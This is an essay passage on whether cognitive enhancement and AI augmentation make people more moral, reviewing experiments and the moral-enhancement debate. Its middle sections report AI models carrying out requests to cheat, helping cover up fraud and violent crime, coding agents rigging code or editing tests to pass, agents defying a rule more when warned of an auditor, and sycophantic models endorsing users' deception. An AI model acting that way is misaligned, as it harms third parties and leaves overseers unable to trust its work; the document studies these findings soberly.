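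They also used a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. When the two outcomes differed only a little in value, high scorers who knew the scores tried to force the one they preferred, and the players coordinated less often. High scorers behaved differently when the outcomes were more unequal.

The loss of trust may have been ordinary caution, since a less able partner is more likely to make mistakes. Trying to force the outcome looks more like a lack of restraint. But a higher test score gave nobody extra power in these games, so the games only approximate a relationship in which one side can impose its will. They do suggest a drawback to making people disclose enhancement, because an augmented person who learns that a partner is unaugmented may treat the partner worse.

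### Honesty and generosity

The economists Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol tested the honesty of 427 Israeli soldiers. Each rolled a die in private and reported the number, and every point earned half an hour's early release from the base. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but the average report from an honest group should be close to 3.5. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test gave more honest reports on average, and the researchers found the same pattern among 156 civilians who played for cash.

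This result is more encouraging than those from the games, because no partner could retaliate and even soldiers who thought ahead had little to gain from honesty. Still, more able soldiers may have had better postings and been less eager to leave. Ability also wasn't randomly assigned, so something in the soldiers' upbringing may explain both their ability and their honesty.

Evidence on generosity is mixed even within a single study. In a 2013 study by Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues, American students played a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to split money with another. Students with higher SAT math scores gave more, but students with higher grades gave less. On a second measure, based on a series of small decisions about sharing, students with higher grades were more generous. Grades and test scores both reflect ability, so these results do not fit a simple rule that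 abler people care more, or less, about others.

### How ethics professors behave

Ethics professors practise moral reasoning for a living. If this practice improved behaviour much, they should behave better than their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could compare the professors' answers with what they had done.

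Ethicists held somewhat stricter views than other professors. For example, 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reported that ethicists did not behave significantly better on any issue. Their actions matched their stated views more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

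Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* describes the same overall result, with ethicists holding stricter attitudes but behaving no better. The main exception was that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian. The article expresses doubt that such studies can settle the question.

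*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) treats the findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning does much to change what people do. That seems fair for everyday matters like these. However, people who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and studying it could have helped them without making them behave better than other professors. All the professors were highly educated, so the comparison tests practice in moral reasoning, not general ability.

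Anyone can now get moral reasoning from AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people rated ethical advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, as highly useful and expert in quality. Once they had seen how good it was, they preferred it to a human's advice in 47% of dilemmas, up from 27%. If years of professional study do little to change ethicists' conduct, AI advice may not change other people's much either.

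More capable models also do not simply give better moral answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) found that newer versions of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian answers to two famous dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Utilitarians would call this progress, but many other philosophers would not.

### Better citizens or a more effective elite

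Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, are more hopeful. They define a civic virtue as a quality people need to be good citizens, and argue that cognitive enhancement could strengthen several. Citizens have to understand policies and judge candidates, but many lack basic skills. By one estimate, it takes an IQ of about 90 to complete an American tax return, which leaves out more than 20% of adults. Along with schooling, drugs or brain stimulation that helped people learn could bring more of them into political debate.

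Jefferson and colleagues argue that better-informed citizens tend to be more tolerant, and are more likely to vote and to attend local meetings. The tolerance matters because knowledge alone would do little good if people used it to support intolerance. They recognise that these links may not be causal, since children from politically active families may get both the knowledge and the habit of voting at home. But they cite several studies that tried to separate cause from effect and concluded that education improves citizenship.

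They then raise a problem for their own argument. Suppose only one group undergoes powerful enhancement. Its members learn how politics works, lobby more effectively and become better at persuading or manipulating everyone else. These people would have many of the skills of good citizens but might use them to direct public decisions towards their own interests, with no net gain to society.

Jefferson and colleagues give several replies. A government could spread the enhancements more evenly. If abler citizens are more cooperative and tolerant, other people would gain something even if only a minority were enhanced. Different groups also share many interests, so an enhanced group that campaigned for better economic management or a cleaner environment would help nearly everyone.

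The reply about shared interests works for clean air, but not for decisions about the elite's own power, such as how closely regulators may inspect its use of AI. The reply about tolerance assumes that ability makes people more considerate, and the experiments give only patchy support for that. Jefferson and colleagues admit in a footnote that people can also use greater intelligence to serve their biases and prejudices. An enhanced elite could sincerely believe that what suited it was good for the country, and argue for that belief very well.

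They do not propose relying on the virtue of enhanced leaders. They argue that enhancing only politicians would not be enough, partly because voters would have to watch for corruption in people much cleverer than themselves. They also cite old research suggesting that voters dislike candidates more than about 20 IQ points above them. That dislike might protect voters from an obviously brilliant leader, but would do little against one who speaks plainly in public and plans with AI in private.

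### Why AI augmentation may be different

Most of this evidence compares people who already differ in ability or education. In Jones's account, high scorers cooperate partly because they are more patient, and they bring that patience to every game. Someone who subscribes to an AI model can do far more the next day, but she is no more patient. The studies of education have the same limit. Years of schooling change what people know and whom they meet, but an AI model can write a letter to a councillor for someone who has never followed local politics.

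AI could still supply the foresight. If a shop owner asks a model whether to cheat a supplier, the answer may include a warning that the supplier will stop delivering. The owner may then cooperate as reliably as the high scorers did. But the owner could also use the same model to identify suppliers who have no other customers and cannot risk complaining.

Evidence about natural ability also concerns people who make their own decisions. When people delegate decisions to an agent, their conduct depends on what they are willing to ask for and what the agent is willing to do.

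### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first main study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, true or not. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

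Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a computer program, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The results for people who delegated were similar in both studies.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were completely honest |
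|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Said what the program should report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever it saw a 2, but people who turned the dial towards profit could get the program to lie without telling it to. Köbis and colleagues think this made it easier for people using the dial to keep seeing themselves as honest. In Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Zoe Rahwan describes this as "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

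The figure of 15% is slightly harsh, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial. Honesty fell even among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and which vagueness cannot explain.

The programs in those studies were simple algorithms. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines for more of it than they asked humans. Another 975 participants acted as the human agents, and many refused to cheat, although they would have earned more by following instructions. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama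 3.3 carried out 79%.

In the fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it for tax, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted an AI model to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, while AI models obeyed roughly 60 to 95%.

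Suppose 100 people who delegate a task ask for full cheating. Human agents would carry out between 25 and 40 of these requests, and the AI models between 60 and 95. Dishonesty could more than double even though the people delegating were no less honest than before. Human assistants have always refused to carry out some of their employers' worst ideas, and employers who replace them with AI lose much of that check.

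Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the AI models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the models from cheating. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances, placed at the end of the user's request. A company could add a similar ban for a form of cheating it had thought of, but it cannot list every form in advance.

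In a supplementary study, people chose agents based on their past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Companies that sell agents could therefore lose buyers by making the agents honest, unless the people the agents deal with can find out whether an agent is honest, as customers could in the version of Erlei's experiment that published each AI's instructions.

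There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing from these percentages. A participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice, and the money came only from a research budget. The experiments did not involve colleagues or long-term clients. After trying the task both with and without delegation, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves next time, so people may delegate dishonest work less readily than the experiments allowed. Delegation can also leave more evidence than a private lie. A court could read an instruction to report only sixes, though a dial set to "maximize profit" would be much weaker evidence.

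### Later work and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently, but related studies show that delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which members of a group had to put enough money into a common fund or risk losing what they had kept. Groups succeeded more often when members delegated their decisions to artificial agents. An agent that follows a plan cannot stop contributing halfway through out of fear or spite. But these participants would share any disaster they caused, whereas a tax cheat leaves the loss to others. The same paper cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, so people may also behave worse when they deal with someone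 else's agent.

Newer AI models differ widely in whether they will help cover up crimes. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violent crime to protect the company's profits. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, while GLM 4.7 always obeyed, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 obeyed half the time. Most of the models helped in most of their runs, so an executive whose agent refused could switch to one that would comply.

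Some agents also cheat when nobody has asked them to. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave coding tasks to 1,260 agents based on seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One test in each task contradicted the instructions, for example by requiring the program to call 1900 a leap year, so the agents could pass every test only by rigging the code or changing the test. In an earlier study with the same seven models, two never cheated and one cheated every time.

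In the new experiment, each team of three agents shared a chat with a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. When this teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of the agents cheated. The share rose to 66.2% when the teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone did, and fell to 55.7% when it said it had left the faulty test unsolved and explained why. The effect varied widely between models, because the message made no difference to those that would always or never have cheated anyway.

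The researchers had also told the agents not to discuss their tasks in the chat, and warned half the teams that a human auditor would read it. The warned teams broke the rule twice as often as the others, whereas people usually become more careful after such a warning. Warning agents like these therefore cannot replace checking their work.

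## The argument that moral improvement must come first

If greater ability does little to improve people's character, raising it gives cruel and reckless people more power along with everyone else. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu concluded from this that cognitive enhancement makes a global catastrophe more likely unless moral enhancement goes with it. The warning was surprising because Savulescu was known for defending almost every other kind of enhancement.

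### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Persson and Savulescu point out in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. John Harris objected that some benefits are just as large, since a smallpox vaccine keeps preventing deaths forever. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a worldwide campaign from 1967 to 1977, whereas deliberately releasing the virus could kill as many people much sooner.

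They also compare a life to a house of cards. A killer has to remove only one of the conditions that keep a person alive, while a rescuer secures just one and leaves the rest to luck. In the extreme case, which they call Ultimate Harm, someone makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do as much good, because nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

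This argument is convincing for one attacker and one rescuer, but an attacker usually faces many defenders. Persson and Savulescu themselves note that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from harming the hundreds of people whose lives depend on them. How easy it is to do harm therefore depends partly on the defences, which more capable people could improve.

The second premise is that cognitive enhancement speeds up science, and science gives more people destructive power. In the middle of the twentieth century, only a few states could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. This forecast may still come true, but bioethicists have long made similar ones, and repeating them doesn't add evidence. *The Bioethicist Who Cried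 "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) calls the misuse of biotechnology for mass destruction a specter that has haunted the field "almost since its inception".

Third, a few malicious people are enough to cause a catastrophe, and a huge population is bound to include some. Harris objected that incompetent people with access to such weapons are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agree, but this limits what moral improvement could achieve, since a kinder laboratory technician can still make a fatal mistake.

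The last premise is that moral dispositions lag behind technology. People evolved in groups of no more than about 150, and they still care most about those near them and about the immediate future. Scientific knowledge also accumulates, so a student can learn in a year mathematics that took centuries to discover, but every generation has to learn honesty and other virtues from the beginning.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that faster science is "in one respect for the worse" until effective moral enhancement exists, and that research into cognitive and moral enhancement should go together. Critics often misread them as saying that cognitive enhancement must wait. They later went further, claiming that technological progress may have become for the worse overall about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means of Ultimate Harm. They think it will remain so until people can handle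 those means responsibly.

### How the risk adds up

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that each such person has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the yearly risk that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Each person's yearly chance | Yearly risk |
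|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 million | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Halving each person's chance of causing a catastrophe still leaves a yearly risk of 39%, which makes a catastrophe within five years more than 90% likely. If the number of people capable of causing one doubled in the meantime, the risk would not fall at all. To reduce the yearly risk from a million such people to 1%, moral enhancement would have to cut each person's chance by 99%.

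How well voluntary enhancement would work depends on how the danger is spread. If everyone is equally dangerous and half of them take a perfect treatment, the risk is again 39%. But suppose that 100 of the million people each have a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest would never cause one. The yearly risk is still 63%. If 90% of the million volunteer for treatment but none of the 100 do, the risk stays at 63%, and people who want to kill strangers are presumably the least likely to volunteer. If the police found and stopped 90 of the 100, the risk would fall to about 10%.

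A mild treatment could reduce risk more than its average effect suggests if everybody took it. Suppose malice follows a bell curve, and only the one person in a million beyond some threshold acts on it each year. Shifting everyone half a standard deviation towards kindness would leave about one person in 13 million beyond the threshold and cut the yearly risk from 63% to about 7%. This is the best case for treating a whole population, and it assumes that the treatment works as well on the most malicious people as on everyone else and that nobody refuses it. The 2008 paper did endorse making moral enhancement compulsory if it became possible, as the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton notes in *The perils of failing to enhance*.

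Moral enhancement could also make some people more dangerous, according to *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*. A man who believes that the end of humanity would spare billions of animals from suffering might be more likely to act on this belief if a drug made him more compassionate.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people do not act independently. If ten attempts came in one year of every decade and none in the other nine, the average would still be one a year, but only about 10% of years would have a catastrophe.

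### The indifferent majority

Persson and Savulescu widened the argument in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. The 2008 paper concentrated on a malicious few, but the book is as much about ordinary people who mean no harm. An article drawn from the book, also titled *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), uses the example of climate change. Billions of people each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide to the air, and most of the harm falls on strangers and on people not yet born. Someone who cuts emissions alone makes a sacrifice that has almost no effect on the climate.

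Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracy will solve this. Its defenders sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, according to which a large group of independent voters who are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong will almost always choose correctly. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's accuracy to 49%, the majority is wrong equally often. Savulescu and Persson think this bias affects votes on the climate.

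Partial and voluntary moral enhancement could help with the climate, because changing the minds of a few per cent of voters can reverse an election, but it might do nothing about the 100 dangerous people in the example. In the book's final chapter, *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) come close to admitting this. They accept that a few people bent on destruction would remain, so they would have the state watch its citizens more closely, at the expense of their right to privacy, and restrict the publication of dangerous research. Protection against attackers would then depend mainly on surveillance, and someone would have to hold the people running it to account.

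The chapter also considers whether better reasoning might be enough. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits it with much of the decline in violence during the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu grant that reasoning helps people extend their sympathy to strangers, but deny that it can replace sympathy. A traveller guided only by reason and self-interest could decide to rob an injured stranger in the wilderness, much as foresight led players in the repeated games to cheat a partner who could not retaliate.

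Some progress on the climate has not required people to become more sympathetic. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, so buyers could choose clean power to save money. Persson and Savulescu never denied that technology would help, but they thought it would not be enough. Global emissions have kept rising since they wrote, which supports their view.

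### The cost of delay

Any drug that made people more just would be a product of science. Fenton argues that Persson and Savulescu's aims therefore conflict, because slowing science would also delay the remedy they consider urgent.

She also thinks they undervalue what science offers. They compared its progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and called taking part almost crazy. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. A farmer whose crops keep failing or a parent whose child has an incurable disease could gain a great deal. Doing without enhancement is also dangerous, because climate change might become irreversible before unenhanced scientists find a way to stop it. Harris similarly objected to the "day-by-day accumulation of premature death and suffering" while people wait.

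Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked anyone to wait. They think we can have both, with cognitive enhancement speeding up science and some of that science going into moral enhancement. This reply removes the inconsistency, but also most of what made the argument alarming. If both kinds of research should go ahead at once, they are in practice only asking for moral enhancement research to get a larger share of the budget.

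How much danger faster science adds remains in dispute. If faster science saved 10 million lives a year but also raised the yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people by one in 800, the expected deaths would cancel the gain, even without counting anyone born later. So a small added risk could outweigh very large benefits, unless faster science also removed other risks of the same size. Persson and Savulescu explicitly leave this balance open, and Fenton gives no figures either.

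### A two-stage compromise

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese want to speed up science without giving everyone new abilities. In their first stage, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would get the more powerful cognitive enhancements, under regulation. The second stage would begin once safe and effective moral enhancement existed. Anyone could then choose it, and only those who did could also get cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese reject compulsion because they think it would violate people's control over their own bodies.

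Gordon and Ragonese admit that the first group might include someone dangerous, but think this unlikely in a small group that has passed psychological screening. If, for example, 100 people in a million are dangerous, 1,000 people chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and screening should lower that further. They also admit that the enhancements might leak to the public, and accept this risk because doing nothing is dangerous too.

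The second stage gives selfish people a reason to accept moral enhancement, which purely voluntary schemes lack. But it works only if the moral enhancer is strong. A malicious person could take a weak one to qualify for a powerful cognitive enhancer, and would become slightly kinder and far more capable. The scheme also needs somebody to control the supply of cognitive enhancement. That might be possible with a new brain implant, but AI companies already sell general-purpose models to anyone who can pay.

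Access to the most powerful AI resembles the first stage in that Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use its least restricted model for cybersecurity and biology. But Anthropic selects them for the work they do, which need not involve making people more moral, and a vetted organisation can still employ an untrustworthy person.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's other main objection concerns freedom. Borrowing from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he argued that being good is worthless without the "freedom to fall". In his view, if a treatment makes it impossible for someone to do wrong, the person deserves no credit for doing right.

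Persson and Savulescu reply that if freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined by prior causes, a treatment that changes some of those causes need not make anyone less free. If the two are incompatible, they argue, free people will sometimes resist the treatment, so it cannot take their freedom away. This second argument is weaker, because a treatment might reduce their freedom without removing it.

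They also use an example in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman decides to do the right thing after weighing the reasons. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have changed her mind if she had been about to choose wrongly. She could not have done wrong, but she still seems to deserve credit, because the mechanism never did anything. This is a good reply to Harris's general claim but a weaker defence of drugs, because a drug that someone takes every morning affects all their decisions.

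Persson and Savulescu's better defence of drugs is that they want to raise everyone's moral motivation to the level that the most moral people already have, not turn people into robots. The most moral people act for reasons, not from a compulsion like a kleptomaniac's, so nobody thinks they are less free than a habitual liar. Researchers would need to test whether a real drug strengthened people's response to reasons or merely dulled some of their desires.

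### The people in charge of the treatment

Sparrow thinks this debate overlooks the power one person would gain over another. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God machine" that changes people's intentions only when they are about to do something seriously immoral. Sparrow argues that even people who never trigger it are unfree, because whoever controls the machine could use it to make them do other things.

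Parents and teachers shape children's morals too, and Persson and Savulescu point out that children do not consent to this either. Sparrow replies that teaching works mostly through language. A teacher ought to be able to justify a rule if a pupil asks why, and the pupil's answer may change the teacher's mind. A drug works without any such exchange. Sparrow recognises in a note that some moral education is much less open to argument, but a pupil can at least dispute a bad lesson later.

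He also doubts that the drugs would count as moral enhancers. Whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing, and ecstasy makes people feel compassionate, but we don't usually say that either makes them more moral. A real moral enhancer would have to make people brave only in a just cause, because courage can help a soldier commit a massacre as easily as prevent one.

Imperfect people would have to develop and apply moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu call the bootstrapping problem. They expect using it wisely to be the hardest part, but reply that people could still improve enough to do so, and that the danger is too serious to leave the possibility unexplored. Sparrow adds that making people docile would be easier than making them good, and some governments would prefer it. He thinks moral enhancement would be too dangerous without educated citizens and strong democratic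 institutions, and probably unnecessary with them.

Sparrow is persuasive about ordinary politics, since institutions strong enough to prevent abuse of moral enhancement drugs could probably also pass a carbon tax. He is less persuasive about people who want to kill on a large scale. Even a just and well-run society would contain some of them, though they would also be the hardest people to treat.

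### What drugs do to moral behaviour

Much of this dispute concerned treatments that did not exist. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles, concluded that many writers overestimated what was feasible, and found remarkably little discussion of safety and side effects.

Persson and Savulescu's main example was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, one player chose how much money to send to a stranger, who received three times that amount and could return any amount. Players who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray sent more, which suggested that it increased trust. However, Carsten de Dreu's group later found that, in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, people on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race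 than someone of their own. People on a placebo showed no such preference.

Oxytocin's effect on trust now looks doubtful. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no effect under conditions like the original ones. Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, took part in the replication. Even a real increase in trust would have a drawback, because people who trust everyone are easier to defraud.

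There is better evidence that drugs acting on serotonin, another chemical messenger in the brain, can change decisions. In a study published in 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues offered volunteers money in return for mild electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. On a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. After a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, they gave up 60 and 73 pence. Both amounts rose by about 70%, so the drug seems to have made people more averse to causing pain in general, without making them care more about others relative to themselves.

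A laboratory effect of this kind may not carry over to everyday life. Yasmina Molero and colleagues (2015) used Swedish records to compare the same people while they were and were not taking antidepressants like citalopram. Convictions for violent crime were no less common during treatment, and among people aged 15 to 24 they were 43% more common. People may start treatment when their lives are going badly, so the drugs may not have caused the increase, but the records provide no evidence that the drugs improve people morally.

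The most encouraging result comes from a study of ADHD treatment, in which Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with the disorder. Men committed 32% fewer crimes, and women 41% fewer, while taking medication, mostly stimulants such as methylphenidate. The medication probably helped them control their impulses. Better impulse control could prevent a fight, but it might also help someone carry out a fraud that takes patience. Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2012 that moral enhancement worthy of the name was practically impossible at the time, and these findings give no reason to think that has changed. Specker and colleagues' advice still seems sound. They recommended concentrating on treating specific disorders and no longer speculating about improving the whole of humanity.

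### AI as a moral adviser

Savulescu has also proposed an approach that needs no drugs. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), which he wrote with Alberto Giubilini, describes an AI system that would take a person's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend what to do. If someone wanted to avoid products made with forced labour, the adviser could investigate every shirt they considered buying, which they could not do themselves. It would also be free from the tiredness, haste and favouritism that lead people to break their own rules.

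Because such an adviser starts from its user's principles, it mainly helps people who already want to act well. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, worried instead that users would simply obey the adviser. They proposed an assistant that would ask people what they meant, point out contradictions and factual mistakes, and leave the decision to them. This answers part of Sparrow's objection to drugs, since a person can argue with the assistant. But the company that built it would still choose which questions it asked.

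AI advice can change what people think is right. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, participants read an argument from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged the case themselves. Their judgments moved towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. It is hard for people to hold an adviser to account for influence they have not noticed.

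Advice may also reinforce people's bad judgments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies that want to keep their customers a reason to offer flattery.

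Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, while Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) tested how people behaved. They gave people AI-written or human-written advice before a die-rolling task in which they could lie for money. Advice to lie made people less honest, but advice to be honest made no difference. This was one task with small stakes, and the AI advice came from an older and much weaker model. Several months of Socratic conversation might do more than a short text, but none of these experiments tried that. So far, the evidence that AI advice can make people behave worse is stronger than the evidence that it can make them behave better.

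### Assistants that refuse

An AI assistant can also prevent harm without improving anyone, by refusing to help. In the catastrophe example, moral enhancement lowers each person's chance of causing a disaster, while reliable refusal lowers the number of people able to cause one. The supplier does not have to find the malicious people or persuade them to take anything. If all 100 dangerous people needed an AI model's help and every model refused, the risk would be zero.

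The risk would rise again quickly if some models complied. If 30 of the 100 found one that did, the yearly risk would be 26%. People can switch to a less strict supplier, or run a freely downloadable model on their own computers and train it to stop refusing. They can also divide a harmful project into requests that look innocent. Suppliers also can't assume that their models will refuse, since the AI models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments were more likely to cheat than human agents were.

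Even an assistant that refused every wrongful request would replace only part of good character. Refusing to forge a tenant's signature can prevent one wrong, but the landlord may forge it himself, and the refusal doesn't make him repair the heating. Nor would it make voters care about future generations. A landlord also shouldn't be able to excuse a fraud by saying that his assistant agreed to help. If people assumed that anything an assistant allowed was permissible, its rules would weaken their sense of responsibility.

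An AI assistant's refusals interfere less with freedom than moral enhancement drugs do. The assistant doesn't alter its user's desires and, like the mechanism in Frankfurt's example, intervenes only when someone tries to do wrong, so an honest user still deserves credit for being honest. But Sparrow's objection to the God machine still applies, because the company that controls the refusals could change them to protect its own interests or to please a government.

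Suppose a journalist wants to find out whether a factory is poisoning a river, and her AI assistant refuses to explain how the chemicals work. The refusal might be a sensible precaution, a mistake or a favour to the factory's owner, and she cannot tell which. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave, which would help her argue that the refusal was wrong. But by Bovens's standard, publishing the rules makes a company transparent without making it accountable. She also needs somebody outside the company who can hear her complaint and order a change.

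Legislators could set the few most important prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, and make companies liable for failing to enforce them. Companies could keep control of less serious matters such as tone. An independent body could review disputed refusals and publish its decisions. Its members would need to see how the models behave in practice, since a published rule is little use if the model does not follow it.

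The same body should check who is exempt. Anthropic's scientists have used a version of its model without the biology safeguards that ordinary customers face. There may be good reasons for this, as there are for letting some laboratories keep dangerous viruses, but it leaves the most capable tools with people whose character nobody outside the company has tested.

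## Whether augmented people could claim higher status or authority

When a company lets its scientists use a model that ordinary customers cannot, the scientists get a small privilege that comes with their job. Philosophers have asked whether people with much greater abilities could claim far larger privileges because of them. Such people might claim that they count for more than others, so their lives and interests should come first, or that they have a right to decide for others.

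The claim to higher status can be true without the claim to authority, and vice versa. Parents can send their seven-year-old to bed even though her life matters as much as theirs. Similarly, if augmented people had a right to run other people's affairs, it would not follow that they could take other people's organs. But either claim would weaken accountability. People with lower status have weaker grounds for complaint when someone harms them, and people who are not allowed to decide for themselves may have trouble getting anyone to hear their complaints.

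### Buchanan's threshold

The debate about status usually starts from a 2009 article by Buchanan. He distinguishes moral status from moral standing, which a being has if it counts morally in its own right. A sheep and a shepherd both have standing, but most people think the shepherd has the higher status. Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than the shepherd has.

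His reason is that personhood has a threshold. On the view he favours, which goes back to Kant, a person is any being that can take part in mutual accountability, which means giving reasons for what it does, responding to other people's reasons and demanding reasons from them. All persons have the same status, however well they do this, which Buchanan calls the moral equality assumption. For example, a barrister is much better than most of her clients at giving reasons, but few people think her life is worth more than theirs.

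Buchanan later explained that this threshold matters so much because it changes how others should treat a being. If a being can respond to reasons, others should reason with it and not manipulate it. They need a special justification to coerce it, and they can hold it responsible for what it does. He could not see how any improvement in reasoning beyond that threshold would matter as much. For example, patients deserve an explanation before an operation whether or not they are unusually good at reasoning.

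On this view, ordinary people remain the equals of augmented people as long as they can ask for reasons and respond to them. But babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities cannot give reasons or respond to them, so anyone who accepts the view needs another explanation of why we may not sacrifice them.

### Agar's case for post-persons

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible and that we should not create them. He agrees that all existing persons are equal, but explains this with weak thresholds rather than a strong one. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but a large enough one might. If the whole human range falls between two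 weak thresholds, people would be equal to one another and a higher status would still be possible.

Agar's example is a language school. Suppose it places students who score below 40 on a Spanish test in the introductory class, those who score from 40 to 79 in the intermediate class, and those who score higher in the advanced class. Students who score 41 and 78 are in the same class, though the second knows far more Spanish, while a student who scores 39 is in the introductory class.

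A line like this does little harm in a school but is much harder to defend if one point decides whether someone may be killed. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan, 2009) makes a similar objection to absolute bans. The mildest act that counts as torture is barely worse than the harshest act that does not, yet an absolute ban on torture would forbid the first even to prevent a catastrophe and might allow the second. Buchanan's threshold also has borderline cases, but he can at least explain what changes when a being crosses it.

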